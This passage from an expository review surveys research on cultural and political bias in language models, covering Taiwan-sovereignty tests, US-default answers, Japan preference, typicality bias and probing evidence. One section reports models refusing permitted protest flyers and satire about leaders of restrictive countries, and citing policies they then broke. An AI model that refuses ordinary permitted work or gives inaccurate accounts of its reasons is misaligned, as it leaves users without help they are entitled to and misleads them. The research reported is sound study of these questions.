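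If the corpus were the only cause, models should favour Beijing more in Chinese than in English. Ko (2026), in *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, reports one that did the opposite. Ko, a member of Taiwan's parliament, put ten questions, such as "Is Taiwan a country?", to 17 models in February 2026. To pass, an answer had to acknowledge Taiwan's sovereignty and self-government and avoid phrases that signal Beijing's claim, such as "inalienable part". Some of the scores out of ten were:

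| Model | Chinese | English |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 | 10 |
| GPT-4o | 8 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 | 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6 | 8 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 5 | 1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 | 1 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0 | 0 |

The results for GPT-4o and the two Claude models fit the corpus explanation, but those for DeepSeek Chat contradict it. Ko suspects that DeepSeek's developers deliberately trained it to promote Beijing's position to foreigners, but calls this speculative.

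The evidence for a reversal is weak. DeepSeek Chat passed four questions in Chinese that it failed in English, and passed none in English that it failed in Chinese. If each of the four had been equally likely to go either way, all four would go the same way one time in eight (2 × ½⁴). Ko reports a probability of 0.046, but the test used relies on an approximation that is poor for so few cases. Kimi's scores in the two languages differ by only one question.

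The script may also have affected the scores. Ko wrote the Chinese questions in traditional characters, which people use in Taiwan but not on the mainland, and acknowledges that these might lead a model to draw on Taiwanese sources. Simplified characters might have produced lower scores.

DeepSeek R1's zero in both languages is harder to attribute to the corpus alone. Waight and colleagues similarly found its answers more favourable to China than GPT-4o's on 99% of their questions. Chinese regulations require AI companies to filter content, and another Chinese model, Qwen3 Max, returned error messages to some of Ko's questions, which suggests a filter outside the model. An equally strong bias in every language could easily come from such filters or from later training. American models provide stronger evidence of the corpus's influence, because their developers have no obvious reason to favour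 Beijing only in Chinese.

### Refusals to criticise

American developers' later training could still have political effects they didn't intend. The Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, tested ten models from six companies in March 2026 for *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026). The models included GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick. The Board's researchers asked them in English, from an Australian internet address, for protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and governments.

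The models refused 34% of such requests about Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand or Turkey, which all enforce laws against political criticism. They refused 14% of those about Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States. According to PBS's *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* (2026), Claude would write a pamphlet against Donald Trump or King Charles but not against the king of Thailand.

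Fortune (2026) presented these refusals and the findings about Chinese media as two forms of one problem, but they may have different causes. When the models gave an opinion, they were more likely to recommend supporting the permissive governments than the restrictive ones, the opposite of what we would expect if they had absorbed official praise. They were also more likely to advise against protesting in restrictive countries, often because of the danger to the protester. This looks more like caution than approval, since developers train models to avoid helping people come to harm, and in Thailand a flyer insulting the king can lead to prison.

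The corpus may contribute to that caution, since a model can learn from news reports that Thailand prosecutes the king's critics. The Oversight Board says it can't determine whether the cause is training data, later training or deliberate restrictions. It also warns against trusting the models' own explanations. Some models cited a general policy against criticising named leaders, then produced a flyer attacking Trump.

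Caution could also have affected the comparisons between Chinese and English. If a model hedges more in Chinese, a judge may pick the hedged answer as the more favourable one even though it contains no praise. One could check this by having a base model, such as Olmo 3's, complete "My opinion on Xi Jinping is" in both languages. If its Chinese completions were already more favourable, preference training could not be the cause.

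## How the most common meaning becomes the default answer

People who ask a chatbot "What does a bride wear?" rarely say where the wedding is. A prompt like this, which doesn't say which country, community or viewpoint it concerns, is underspecified, and the answer a model tends to give is its default output. The corpus may contain dozens of good answers, but the user normally sees only one.

### A mixture over cultures

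We can write the probability of an answer as a sum over the cultures that the answer might assume:

p(y | x) = Σ p(c | x) p(y | x, c)

Here x is the prompt, y is an answer and c is a culture. The term p(c | x) is the probability that the model's answer assumes culture c, and p(y | x, c) is the probability that the answer is y given that assumption.

Suppose a model's answers about the bride assume an American wedding 50% of the time, an Indian one 30% of the time and a Chinese one 20% of the time. Suppose also that a white dress appears in 90% of the American answers, 5% of the Indian ones and 30% of the Chinese ones. The probability of a white dress is then:

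0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.525

The formula separates two faults that look the same to a user in Jaipur. The model may have learned little about Indian weddings, in which case p(y | x, c) is wrong. Or it may have learned a lot about them but seldom answer as if the wedding were Indian, in which case p(c | x) is too small.

The formula doesn't imply that a model picks a culture before it starts writing. Many answers also fit every culture equally well, such as the shirts and jeans that made up most of OLMo-7B's answers about clothing.

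### How sampling sharpens the mixture

Before each random draw, the software raises every token's probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. At a temperature of 0.5 the power is 2, so shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 become 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04 before rescaling. The final percentages are:

| Temperature | American | Indian | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
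| 2 | 42 | 32 | 26 |
| 1 | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 66 | 24 | 11 |
| Always take the likeliest token | 100 | 0 | 0 |

The same model, with the same knowledge, mentions Indian weddings in three answers out of ten at one setting and never at another.

These figures assume that a single token decides the culture, as it would if every answer began with the name of a country. Otherwise, sharpening can have a different effect. Suppose the American answers begin in five different ways, each with a probability of 10%, while the Indian answers all begin one way and the Chinese answers all begin another. The most likely opening is then the Indian one, and at a temperature of 0.5 the shares become 28% American, 50% Indian and 22% Chinese. Sharpening therefore favours the most common wording, which often, but not always, belongs to the most common culture.

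A temperature of 1 keeps the model's own proportions, so a woman in Chengdu would still get an answer about Chinese weddings only one time in five. To give her one more often, the model needs some clue about who is asking.

### The language of the prompt

The language of a prompt is often the best clue to which culture it comes from. By Bayes' rule, p(c | x), the probability of culture c given prompt x, is proportional to how common the culture is in the corpus multiplied by how likely its writers are to produce that prompt. Suppose 30% of the writing about weddings is Indian and 50% is American, and that a tenth of the Indian writing is in Hindi but only one part in 10,000 of the American writing is. A Hindi prompt then makes an Indian wedding 600 times as likely as an American one (0.3 × 0.1 against 0.5 × 0.0001). A model that predicted text perfectly would almost never describe an American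 wedding in Hindi unless someone asked for one.

Early chatbots fell far short of this. Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Countries Celebrate Thanksgiving*, asked three OpenAI models to list ten public holidays, and did the same for songs, books, films, celebrities, heroes, history and mountains. They asked in English and ten other languages without naming a country. An item scored a point if, according to Wikipedia, it belonged to the culture of the language they had used. When they asked in Chinese for public holidays, ChatGPT's list included Thanksgiving, Halloween, St Patrick's Day and the Fourth of July. The average scores out of ten were:

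| Model | English | Other languages | Chinese alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | 8.8 | 3.1 | 7.0 |
| ChatGPT | 7.3 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4 | 7.5 | 1.2 | 1.8 |

Some of these low scores are too harsh. Italians listen to many songs in English, so an Italian list that includes some isn't necessarily a mistake. The holidays are better evidence, because the Fourth of July isn't a public holiday in China.

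The newer models did worse than text-davinci-003. Wang and colleagues suggest this is because OpenAI gave them more safety training, most of it in English, but the models differed in other ways too, so this is only a guess. ERNIE, a Chinese model trained on both Chinese and English text, scored 7.6 in Chinese and 6.0 in English, so the problem wasn't inevitable.

Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in values. They placed ChatGPT's answers to the World Values Survey, an international survey of people's beliefs, on the map that social scientists use to compare countries. When ChatGPT answered in languages other than English, its average distance was 0.39 from people who speak the language and only 0.10 from English speakers. The gap was much smaller on a politics quiz, where the distances were 0.25 from speakers of the language and 0.20 from English speakers. In Hindi and Indonesian,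 ChatGPT's quiz answers were closer to those of the language's speakers than to those of English speakers.

### American facts in other languages

OpenAI has replaced all three of those models. *Location Not Found* (Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4. Its test, LocQA, has 44 questions whose answers depend on the country, such as "What is the national emergency phone number?" and "What is the shape of a stop sign?" Annotators translated the questions into 12 languages and supplied 2,156 answers for the main countries where people speak each language.

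An American answer isn't always a sign of bias. According to LocQA, for instance, the legal drinking age is 21 in both Indonesia and the United States. The score therefore subtracts the overlap that would occur anyway:

US bias = share of responses containing the US answer − share of local answers that match the US answer

In the 11 languages other than English, the US answer appeared in 50% of responses on average, although it matched only 26% of the local answers. The average bias was therefore 0.24, ranging from about zero for Falcon 3 to 0.42 for Grok 4.

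The 50% figure overstates the problem because it includes responses that give the US answer alongside the right one. When the researchers asked in Korean for "my" international phone code, one model gave South Korea's code first and then those of the United States and Japan. Responses with additions like this made up 17.5% of the total and are unlikely to mislead users. In another 8.7%, the model chose an answer that was valid for the United States over others that were valid for the language. For example, it gave 911 as the emergency number when asked in Spanish, which is wrong in Spain. The most serious cases, in which an American fact replaced the local one, made up 6.5%. When asked in French when "the constitution" was signed, one model gave the date for the US Constitution, 17 September 1787.

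The bias also depended heavily on the subject. It was 0.30 for questions about the state and its infrastructure, but 0.07 for leisure and culture and 0.05 for law. A model can lower its score by giving no definite answer, which happened in 18% of responses. However, the ranking of models stayed much the same when Mor-Lan and colleagues left those responses out.

Models sometimes gave the US answer even after Mor-Lan and colleagues removed the ambiguity by stating the country. Among models that were right more than 70% of the time, the more accurate ones gave the US answer in a larger share of their errors (a correlation of 0.64). They still made fewer errors of every kind, including wrong US answers.

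### Countries that share a language

Language is a weaker clue to which country is meant when many countries share it. Mor-Lan and colleagues compared how often models gave each country's answers with how often they would if they treated all the countries sharing a language equally. In Spanish, models favoured the United States, Spain, Mexico and Argentina over Honduras, Bolivia, Nicaragua and El Salvador. In English they favoured the United States over South Africa, New Zealand and Australia, and in French they favoured France over Haiti, Mali and the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

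Countries with more speakers generally scored higher. A tenfold increase in speakers added about 0.19 to a country's score, where 1 means equal treatment. Mor-Lan and colleagues describe the low scores of small countries as erasure, but equal treatment is a debatable standard. Mexico has more than ten times as many people as Honduras, so someone who asks a question in Spanish is far more likely to be Mexican than Honduran. If models reflected the number of speakers, Honduran answers would be much rarer than they are. Some of the similarity between the two countries' scores arises because an answer that is valid in both counts for both. A Mexican answer still serves a Honduran poorly, but the standard that suits most users conflicts with the one that treats countries equally.

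The number of speakers explained only about 41% of the variation between countries. The Congo has tens of millions of French speakers but still did badly, so how much people publish online probably also matters.

### The pull of Japan

LocQA tests which country a model assumes. Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados (2026), in *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?*, instead told models to pick a country. Their dataset, CROQ (Culture-Related Open Questions), has 1,320 questions on 66 subjects, from mythology to labour. GPT-5.1 helped write the questions, and the researchers checked them for accidental mentions of places. A typical prompt contained a question about what values shape family life "in region/place", followed by "Be brief. Choose yourself the place."

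The researchers asked eight models the questions in 24 languages, which gave 31,680 answers per model. GPT-4o mini then listed the countries in each answer, up to five. It was right in 98% of the 264 cases they checked by hand, though these covered only English, Spanish, Catalan and Basque.

The first column of figures below counts mentions of countries where the language of the prompt is official. The other two leave out such mentions, so answers in Japanese don't count towards Japan's total, and answers in English don't count towards the United States' total.

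| Model | Countries of the prompt's language, per 100 questions | Japan | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 78 | 811 | 944 |
| Magistral Small | 73 | 1,754 | 1,254 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 71 | 1,861 | 483 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Exp | 69 | 2,104 | 1,006 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66 | 2,701 | 1,074 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 65 | 1,601 | 1,200 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64 | 1,493 | 1,493 |
| Command R | 43 | 936 | 2,064 |

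The language of a question strongly affected which countries all of these models named. The effect was strongest in languages with little text online. Models mentioned a local country 83 times per 100 questions in Assamese and 79 times in Sundanese, but only 31 times in English, even though English is official in many countries. Models also named a wider range of countries in languages with more text in Common Crawl (a rank correlation of 0.84).

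When models chose countries further afield, they mostly chose Japan or the United States. Fernandez de Landa and colleagues write in one place that six of the eight models favoured Japan and in another that five did. Their counts support five, with two models favouring the United States and Gemini tied.

The totals make Japan's lead look larger than it is. They include the 2,893 times models named Japan in English, but not the 2,028 times they named the United States in English. If we leave out English and Japanese prompts, Japan leads by 10,368 mentions to 8,782, and each country leads in 11 of the remaining 22 languages. Japan's advantage is concentrated in languages with a lot of text online, such as Chinese, Russian, French and Spanish, while the United States leads in Korean, Persian, Swahili and Bengali.

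The result in English is harder to explain away, because models named Japan more often than the United States even though American writers produced much of the English text online. The rankings varied somewhat by subject. Across all the languages, the United States led on geography and the economy, Japan fell to third or fourth place on politics and history, and South Korea came third on media and entertainment.

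Fernandez de Landa and colleagues don't establish why models choose Japan. Part of the reason may be that the instruction to choose a place invites an interesting example. As with biryani recipes, writers tend to name the country only when they explain a custom to outsiders, and English text about Japan is often written for outsiders. A model could learn from such text to answer questions about "culture" with Japan, yet still give the American emergency number when a question names no country. If so, CROQ and LocQA measure different defaults, and their results don't contradict each other.

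### Before and after fine-tuning

To find out when these preferences arise, Fernandez de Landa and colleagues asked the English questions of OLMo models from three stages of training. The base models left many questions unanswered, so the table gives mentions per 100 answered questions, calculated from the researchers' counts.

| Model | Stage | Japan | United States | Countries named | Entropy |
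|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | Base | 5 | 8 | 102 | 0.84 |
| | Supervised fine-tuning | 12 | 49 | 151 | 0.63 |
| | Final | 13 | 45 | 158 | 0.64 |
| OLMo 2 32B | Base | 5 | 19 | 88 | 0.77 |
| | Supervised fine-tuning | 28 | 30 | 151 | 0.65 |
| | Final | 17 | 29 | 161 | 0.71 |
| Olmo 3 7B | Base | 5 | 26 | 114 | 0.74 |
| | Supervised fine-tuning | 32 | 17 | 145 | 0.66 |
| | Final | 37 | 13 | 124 | 0.64 |

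Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its mentions across countries. It is 1 if the model names every country on its list equally often, and close to 0 if it names one country nearly every time. After fine-tuning, these models named more countries but spread their mentions less evenly. Both can happen at once because a model can name Japan 400 times and still name a hundred other countries once or twice each.

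The models shifted most during supervised fine-tuning and much less in later stages. OLMo 2 7B moved towards the United States, while Olmo 3 7B moved away from it and towards Japan.

Eight other open models, from the Llama 3.1, Gemma 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5 families, show a similar pattern. On average, the base versions named 116 countries and the fine-tuned versions named 149, while entropy fell from 0.73 to 0.65. Fernandez de Landa and colleagues write that entropy fell for every model, but it rose slightly for Gemma 2 9B. They also report that fine-tuned models named both Japan and the United States more often, but the base models left an average of 243 questions unanswered, compared with 13 for the fine-tuned models. Measured as a share of answered questions, the preference for Japan rose on average from 14% to 26%, while the preference for the United States slipped from 28% to 26%.

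The entropy figures also need some caution because they appear to be divided, as is usual, by the logarithm of the number of countries named, which lowers the score of a model that adds many rarely named countries. Without that division, the final OLMo 2 32B has slightly higher entropy than its base model (3.6 against 3.4).

A bigger difficulty is that the base models got a different prompt. Because a base model only continues text, the researchers first showed it some sample questions and answers, two of which named a country. They counted any answer that repeated one of those countries as unanswered. Under this rule, 608 of the 1,320 questions counted as unanswered for the Olmo 3 base model, so its figures cover only about half the questions. The researchers also gave the same prompt to the final OLMo models, which still favoured the United States and Japan. The prompt therefore can't explain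 the whole shift, though it may have affected its size.

LocQA's comparison is fairer because Mor-Lan and colleagues gave base and fine-tuned models the same three sample questions, such as "What is 2+2?", none of which mentioned a country. In every model family, the fine-tuned versions gave the US answer more often. They also gave more equal treatment to countries that share a language, which at first seems to contradict the increase in US answers.

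Fine-tuning increases US bias because fine-tuned models list more answers. For example, a model might answer a question in Spanish with the rules in Spain, Mexico, Argentina and the United States, which covers more countries but also adds an American answer. The models whose lists grew most had the largest increases in US bias (a correlation of 0.95). Mor-Lan and colleagues call this increase a "Cultural Alignment Tax". But a list may well be the most helpful reply to a user who didn't name a country, and the tax would be smaller if the score ignored American answers that appear next to the correct local one.

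### When raters reward the familiar

Researchers asked one chatbot for a joke about cars five times, and each time it joked that the car got a flat tyre because it ran over a fork in the road. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) attributes such repetition partly to the people who rate answers during preference training. Psychologists have found that people tend to like what is familiar and easy to read. If raters do too, preference training will favour typical answers even when others are just as good.

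The argument takes four steps.

1. Assume that the reward for an answer is its true quality plus a bonus for being typical. The original model's own probabilities, π₀, serve as the measure of how typical an answer is, and α is the strength of the bonus: r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π₀(y | x).
2. Preference training looks for the model π that earns the highest average reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. The strength of the penalty is β.
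3. This problem has a known solution: π(y | x) is proportional to π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β).
4. Substituting the reward from step 1 turns the bonus into an extra power of π₀, so π(y | x) is proportional to π₀(y | x)^(1 + α/β) × exp(r_true(x, y) / β).

If several answers are equally good, the last factor is the same for all of them, so only the power affects their relative probabilities. Preference training then changes the original probabilities in the same way as sampling at a low temperature. If α equals β, the power is 2, and shares of 50%, 30% and 20% become about 66%, 24% and 11%. Sampling from this model at a temperature of 0.5 squares the shares again, which gives 87%, 11% and 2%.

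To test for the bonus, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers that shared a prompt and a correctness score, raters tended to find the more typical answer more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 or 0.65, depending on which base model was used to measure typicality. In four more preference datasets, one of them rated by GPT-4 rather than people, the preferred answer was also the more typical one between 54% and 62% of the time.

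We can't put these estimates directly into the formula, because they use the average log probability per token, while the formula uses the total for the whole answer. For answers of 100 tokens, an estimate of 0.57 per token corresponds to an α of only 0.0057. If β were 0.1, the power would be about 1.06, not the 6.7 we would get by using 0.57 as α. A power of 1.06 would change shares of 50%, 30% and 20% only to 51%, 30% and 19%. It could still affect the wording of long answers, whose probabilities differ by much larger factors. The study is therefore good evidence that raters favour typical text, but not good evidence of how much this narrows a model's answers.

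Equally correct answers can still differ in quality. The more typical answer may also be clearer, and raters would then be right to prefer it. Zhang and colleagues also didn't test whether raters favour typical cultures. An American rater may find a white wedding dress more familiar than a red one, but a rater in Jaipur probably won't. The formula predicts narrowing towards the most common culture in the corpus only if the raters' sense of what is normal matches the corpus.

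Supervised fine-tuning, which comes before preference training, also reduces variety. Zhang and colleagues had Tulu 3 70B write poems at several stages of training and measured how much the poems differed in meaning. The score fell by about half at each stage, from 45.4% for the base model to 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8% after preference training.

Users can recover some of the lost variety by asking for it. Zhang and colleagues suggest requesting several answers together with their probabilities. Models asked just to name a US state kept returning a few, such as California and Texas, but when Claude Sonnet 4 was asked for states with probabilities, its figures were close to how often each state appears in a public corpus. The probabilities may be unnecessary, since *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reports that this method did about as well as asking for all the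 answers, or slightly worse.

### Whose opinions later training adds

The later stages can also change the opinions a model expresses. Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, compared versions of Llama 2 and Mistral 7B from before and after fine-tuning and preference training. They used 245 survey questions that people in seven countries had answered, and measured how closely each model's answers matched those of each country. For Llama 2, the differences in percentage points were:

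| Agreement with the US minus agreement with | Base model | Chat model |
|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 0.3 | 4.5 |
| China | 1.4 | 3.1 |
| Nigeria | −2.5 | 3.5 |

Before this training, all the models agreed more with Nigerians than with Americans, and afterwards they agreed more with Americans. Agreement with Germany, Australia and Brazil hardly changed relative to agreement with the United States. These effects are small, and developers have long since replaced the models, but the effects were consistent across the models Ryan and colleagues tested.

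Ryan and colleagues also found a case in which a bias in the training signal didn't reach the chatbot. Developers often train a reward model to predict which answers raters would prefer, and use its scores to train the chatbot. Ryan and colleagues gave the reward model behind a chatbot called Starling 554 questions from Reddit, such as which country has the best flag, and compared its scores for answers naming different countries. Its ranking of countries closely matched how favourably Americans rated them in a 2017 Gallup poll (a correlation of 0.93). Yet Starling itself continued to rank countries much as its base model did. Ryan and colleagues suggest that preference training has little effect on subjects that its prompts don't cover. The formula for typicality bias describes training that has fully reached its goal for every prompt, but real training may never reach that goal for many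 cultural questions.

Newer experiments suggest that supervised fine-tuning is the more important stage. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 and Qwen 3 base models and saved copies along the way. They asked each copy 550 questions on subjects such as immigration and abortion, and GPT-4o classified the answers as supportive, neutral or opposed.

The choice of fine-tuning data made a large difference. Training the smaller Llama model on WildChat, a dataset of real conversations with ChatGPT, raised its probability of a neutral answer about immigration by 0.38, mostly in the first tenth of training. The same model trained on Alpaca, a set of machine-written tasks and answers, became more supportive of immigration instead, by 0.15.

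Bhatia and colleagues conclude that standard preference training rarely changes these stances, because the preferred and rejected answers in the usual datasets express nearly the same views. Their conclusion fits the results for DPO, a common method, better than those for SimPO. Support for immigration rose by only 0.02 with DPO, but by 0.18 with SimPO, more than it had after fine-tuning on Alpaca. When the researchers built a dataset in which the preferred and rejected answers clearly took different sides, preference training changed the models' stances.

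Fine-tuning data may also help explain why models from different companies have similar defaults. Bhatia and colleagues think WildChat made models neutral because its answers came from GPT-3.5, which usually avoided taking sides. If several developers trained their models on the same chatbot's answers, a tendency to use Japanese examples could have spread the same way. Ai2 has published the fine-tuning data for its OLMo models, so researchers could count how often Japan appears in it, remove those examples and retrain the models.

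## Meanings a model lacks and meanings it holds but does not produce

When a chatbot describes a white dress to a bride in Jaipur, it may have learned little about Indian weddings, or it may not be using what it has learned. To fix the answer, a developer needs to find out which is the case.

### Different causes, different predictions

A model lacks a community's meaning if no prompt would bring it out, because training never put it there. A model holds the meaning without producing it if the usual prompt fails but some other prompt, or a small change to the model's internal state, succeeds. The two cases lead to different predictions:

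| | The model lacks the meaning | The model holds it but doesn't produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the culture in the prompt | Answers stay vague, or borrow from another culture | Answers become specific and correct |
| Examining the internal state | No trace of the meaning | The meaning is detectable |
| Further training | Needs new text about the community | A little practice at answering may be enough |

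It is much easier to show that a model holds a meaning than that it lacks one. One successful prompt proves that the model holds the meaning, but even after a hundred prompts have failed, another might succeed.

*Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (2025) provides some of the best evidence that models hold local answers. The researchers recorded a model's internal state for prompts with and without a statement such as "I live in Turkey". The difference between the two states is a list of numbers called a steering vector, and adding it to the model's state during a prompt that named no country made the answers more local. Adding the average of the vectors from every culture except the one being tested also made the answers more local, though less than naming the country did. If the tested culture is Turkey, a vector made without any Turkish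 prompts can't have supplied facts about Turkey, so the model must already have had them.

A model can also fail to recall something even when the prompt makes clear what it should recall. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) found that leading models had encoded nearly all the facts it tested but often failed to retrieve them. The models recalled many of these facts when they were allowed to reason before answering. The test covered facts in general, and customs that few people have written about are more likely to be missing from a model altogether.

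### What a probe can detect

A language model processes text in layers, and at each layer it represents every token as a list of numbers, often several thousand long, called a hidden state. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property from these hidden states. To test for nationality, they might collect hidden states from texts labelled "British" or "Chinese", train the probe on most of them and test it on the rest. If the probe does better than guessing, the hidden states contain information about nationality.

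A probe's success doesn't show that the model uses the information, because the probe may rely on numbers in the hidden state that have no effect on what the model writes. To test whether they have an effect, researchers have to change the hidden state and see whether the output changes, as in the steering experiment.

In *Nationality encoding in language model hidden states*, Jackson, Li and Edelstein (2026) had Gemma 3 4B write 270 introductions to research articles, half as a British academic or student and half as a Chinese one. Their best probe of the model's hidden states identified the nationality 96.8% of the time. Accuracy fell to about 50% when they shuffled the labels, so the probe's success wasn't merely due to its being flexible enough to fit any labels. A classifier given only the words of the texts did no better than guessing. They also found no significant difference between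 the British and Chinese texts in grammar or in the frequency of hedging.

Jackson and colleagues conclude that the model encodes cultural differences in rhetoric that don't appear in its writing. But the prompt had told the model to write as a British or Chinese person, and a model can draw on the whole prompt while it writes each token, so the probe may have detected only that the word "Chinese" came earlier. The probe also worked on most kinds of prompt it hadn't been trained on, but this doesn't rule out the simpler explanation, because all the prompts used the same six descriptions of the writer.

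### Gods that models recognise but don't name

The mythology experiment in Chelombitko, Chelombitko and Hämäläinen (2026), *Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded*, avoids this problem by leaving the culture out of the probe's prompt. The researchers took 27 roles from a standard index of folklore, such as the sun god and the divine smith, and listed who fills each one in ten traditions, including Greek, Finnish, Ukrainian and Chinese. They then tested 18 open models in three ways:

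1. The model processed a sentence such as "Ilmarinen embodies the role of the divine craftsman", and a probe had to identify the tradition (Finnish) from the hidden states.
2. The model had to choose the Finnish smith from a list of the ten traditions' smiths.
3. The model had to name the Finnish smith without a list.

Guessing would score about 10% on the first two. Some of the results, in per cent:

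| Model | Probe | Multiple choice | Free answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 88 | 74 | 25 |
| Phi-4 | 86 | 86 | 31 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 86 | 76 | 32 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 88 | 95 | 35 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 69 | 96 | 42 |
| Average of all 18 | 79 | 67 | 26 |

In every model, the most common result was that the probe identified the tradition but the model did not give the right name. Chelombitko and colleagues conclude that the models have the cultural knowledge but lose it when they turn their internal state into words.

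The gap is real but probably smaller than these figures suggest. The probe involves identifying a tradition from a name, while the free answer requires producing a name when given only the tradition. Plenty of people could say that Ilmarinen sounds Finnish without being able to name a Finnish god. A classifier that used only the spelling of the names got 60% right, so the average multiple-choice score of 67% is weak evidence of knowledge, though spelling can't easily explain scores of 95%.

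The answer key also makes the free answers look worse than they are. It gives Apollo as the Greek sun god and Baldr as the Norse one, so a model that answered Helios or Sól, both reasonable choices, would apparently get no credit. The multiple-choice test avoided this problem because it didn't list those names.

When the models answered wrongly, they tended to refuse, hedge or give another name from the right tradition, rather than replace a less famous god with Zeus as the paper's abstract implies. When a model got all five versions of a question wrong, its answers began with the same word only 1.1% of the time. The clearest sign of a dominant tradition replacing another came from multiple-choice questions about Rome, where 49% of the errors were the Greek counterpart. However, the answer key gives the same name, such as Apollo, for both traditions in at least three roles, so some of those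 answers may have been correct.

Changing the language of the question provides better evidence that models hold names they don't produce, because a model that names a god in Finnish but not in English must have the name. Chelombitko and colleagues also asked the questions in a modern language linked to each tradition, such as Finnish or, for Egypt, Arabic. English worked better for Greek and Egyptian gods, by 24 and 18 percentage points. Finnish and Chinese worked better for their own gods, by 6 and 7 points, but that is barely more than the 4-point difference between two English versions of the Mesopotamian questions. Counting a name as recovered if it appeared in either language raised the total by 8 points over the better language alone. Asking more questions in English didn't produce the same gain.

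### CultureScope and cultural flattening

A model may also hold information about a culture but confuse it with information about a neighboring one. Yu, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Entangled in Representations*, call this cultural flattening and propose CultureScope, a method for measuring it inside a model. They tested versions of Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Aya Expanse with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

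Suppose the model answers "Zakynthos" when asked where Greeks like to go on holiday. CultureScope takes the hidden states for that answer and inserts them into a second prompt, which makes the model list related things, perhaps Rhodes, Crete and Istanbul. It then discards the items least related to the question. Repeating this for many questions about many countries produces a list for each country of the items that came up and how often each one did.

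The next step is to find the items that are distinctive of a country. If item k appears g times for country y, and E is the number of times we would expect if items were spread evenly in proportion to the length of each country's list, its distinctiveness is:

χ(k, y) = max(0, g − E)² / E

The flattening score from a target country t to a source country s adds up the distinctiveness of t's items, but only for items that are also more common than expected in s:

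F(t → s) = Σ χ(k, t), over every k for which χ(k, s) > 0

As an invented example, suppose mooncakes appear 25 times for China and 10 times for South Korea, against an expected 4 for each. Their distinctiveness is 21²/4, or about 110, for China and 6²/4, or 9, for South Korea. Mooncakes add 110 to the score from China to South Korea and 9 to the score from South Korea to China. If they had appeared only three times for South Korea, they would add nothing to either score.

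In Llama 3.1, the scores from China to South Korea and from Iran to Azerbaijan were among the highest. The formula gives little weight to things that are common everywhere, but it can't separate a model's mixing of two cultures from customs that neighbours share, and some of the overlap between China and Korea comes from their shared history.

Yu and colleagues think Assam and Ethiopia had low scores simply because the models have learned too little about these places to have anything distinctive to mix up. The models' answers to multiple-choice questions support this. The models were less accurate than average on cultures with little text online, but Llama and Aya showed no reliable preference for wrong answers that came from well-documented cultures. Qwen did. We would expect the Llama and Aya results if a meaning is missing, and Yu and colleagues therefore recommend teaching models more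 about such cultures instead of only trying to remove bias.

For better-documented cultures, the model held some knowledge that could be recovered. Adding the items that CultureScope had found to the original question raised Llama's accuracy from 48% to 55%. Adding a sentence that repeated the culture's name from the question didn't help.

### English in the middle layers

People sometimes say that chatbots think in English and translate at the last moment. If so, a model might hold a Hindi speaker's idea of family but lose it when it processes the idea in English.

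*Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) studied Llama 2, whose training text was about 90% English. The study used the logit lens, which converts the hidden state at an intermediate layer into a prediction of the next word, as if that layer were the last. When Llama 2 translated the French "fleur" into Chinese, the middle layers gave the English "flower" a higher probability than the Chinese word. In the largest version, which has 80 layers, English was more probable than Chinese from about layer 41 to layer 70, and Chinese was more probable after that.

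*Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (Schut, Gal and Farquhar, 2025) extended the test to whole sentences in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin. When Llama 3.1 70B wrote in French about a boat on a lake, the English words "water", "lake" and "sun" appeared in the middle layers, but English equivalents of "du" and "le" did not. In Mandarin, 71% of the words that Gemma 2 27B wrote had passed through an English equivalent, compared with 41% for Aya 23 35B, which its developers trained on 23 languages. Steering vectors made from English sentences were also better at changing the topic of a French or German sentence than vectors made from sentences in the same language. Because steering alters the hidden states, this result is stronger evidence than the lens alone that English has a special role.

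Neither study shows that the concepts are English. The logit lens can only express a hidden state as a word from the model's vocabulary, so it will return "family" for any state closer to "family" than to other words, whatever else the state contains. Wendler and colleagues found that most of what the middle layers held had little bearing on the next word and could include information about the context or the target language. They conclude that the model works with concepts biased towards English, and leave open whether this affects its answers. Schut and colleagues go further, saying that the models make key decisions in a space closest to English, but they also found that facts such as the capital of Canada are represented in partly the same way across languages.

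Flowers and lakes are also poor test cases for cultural differences in meaning, since a French lake is much like an English one. A better test would use words whose usual translations have different implications, such as the words for "family" or "duty" in Hindi and English, and check whether the model's middle layers preserve the Hindi implications.

### Telling a model whose answers to give

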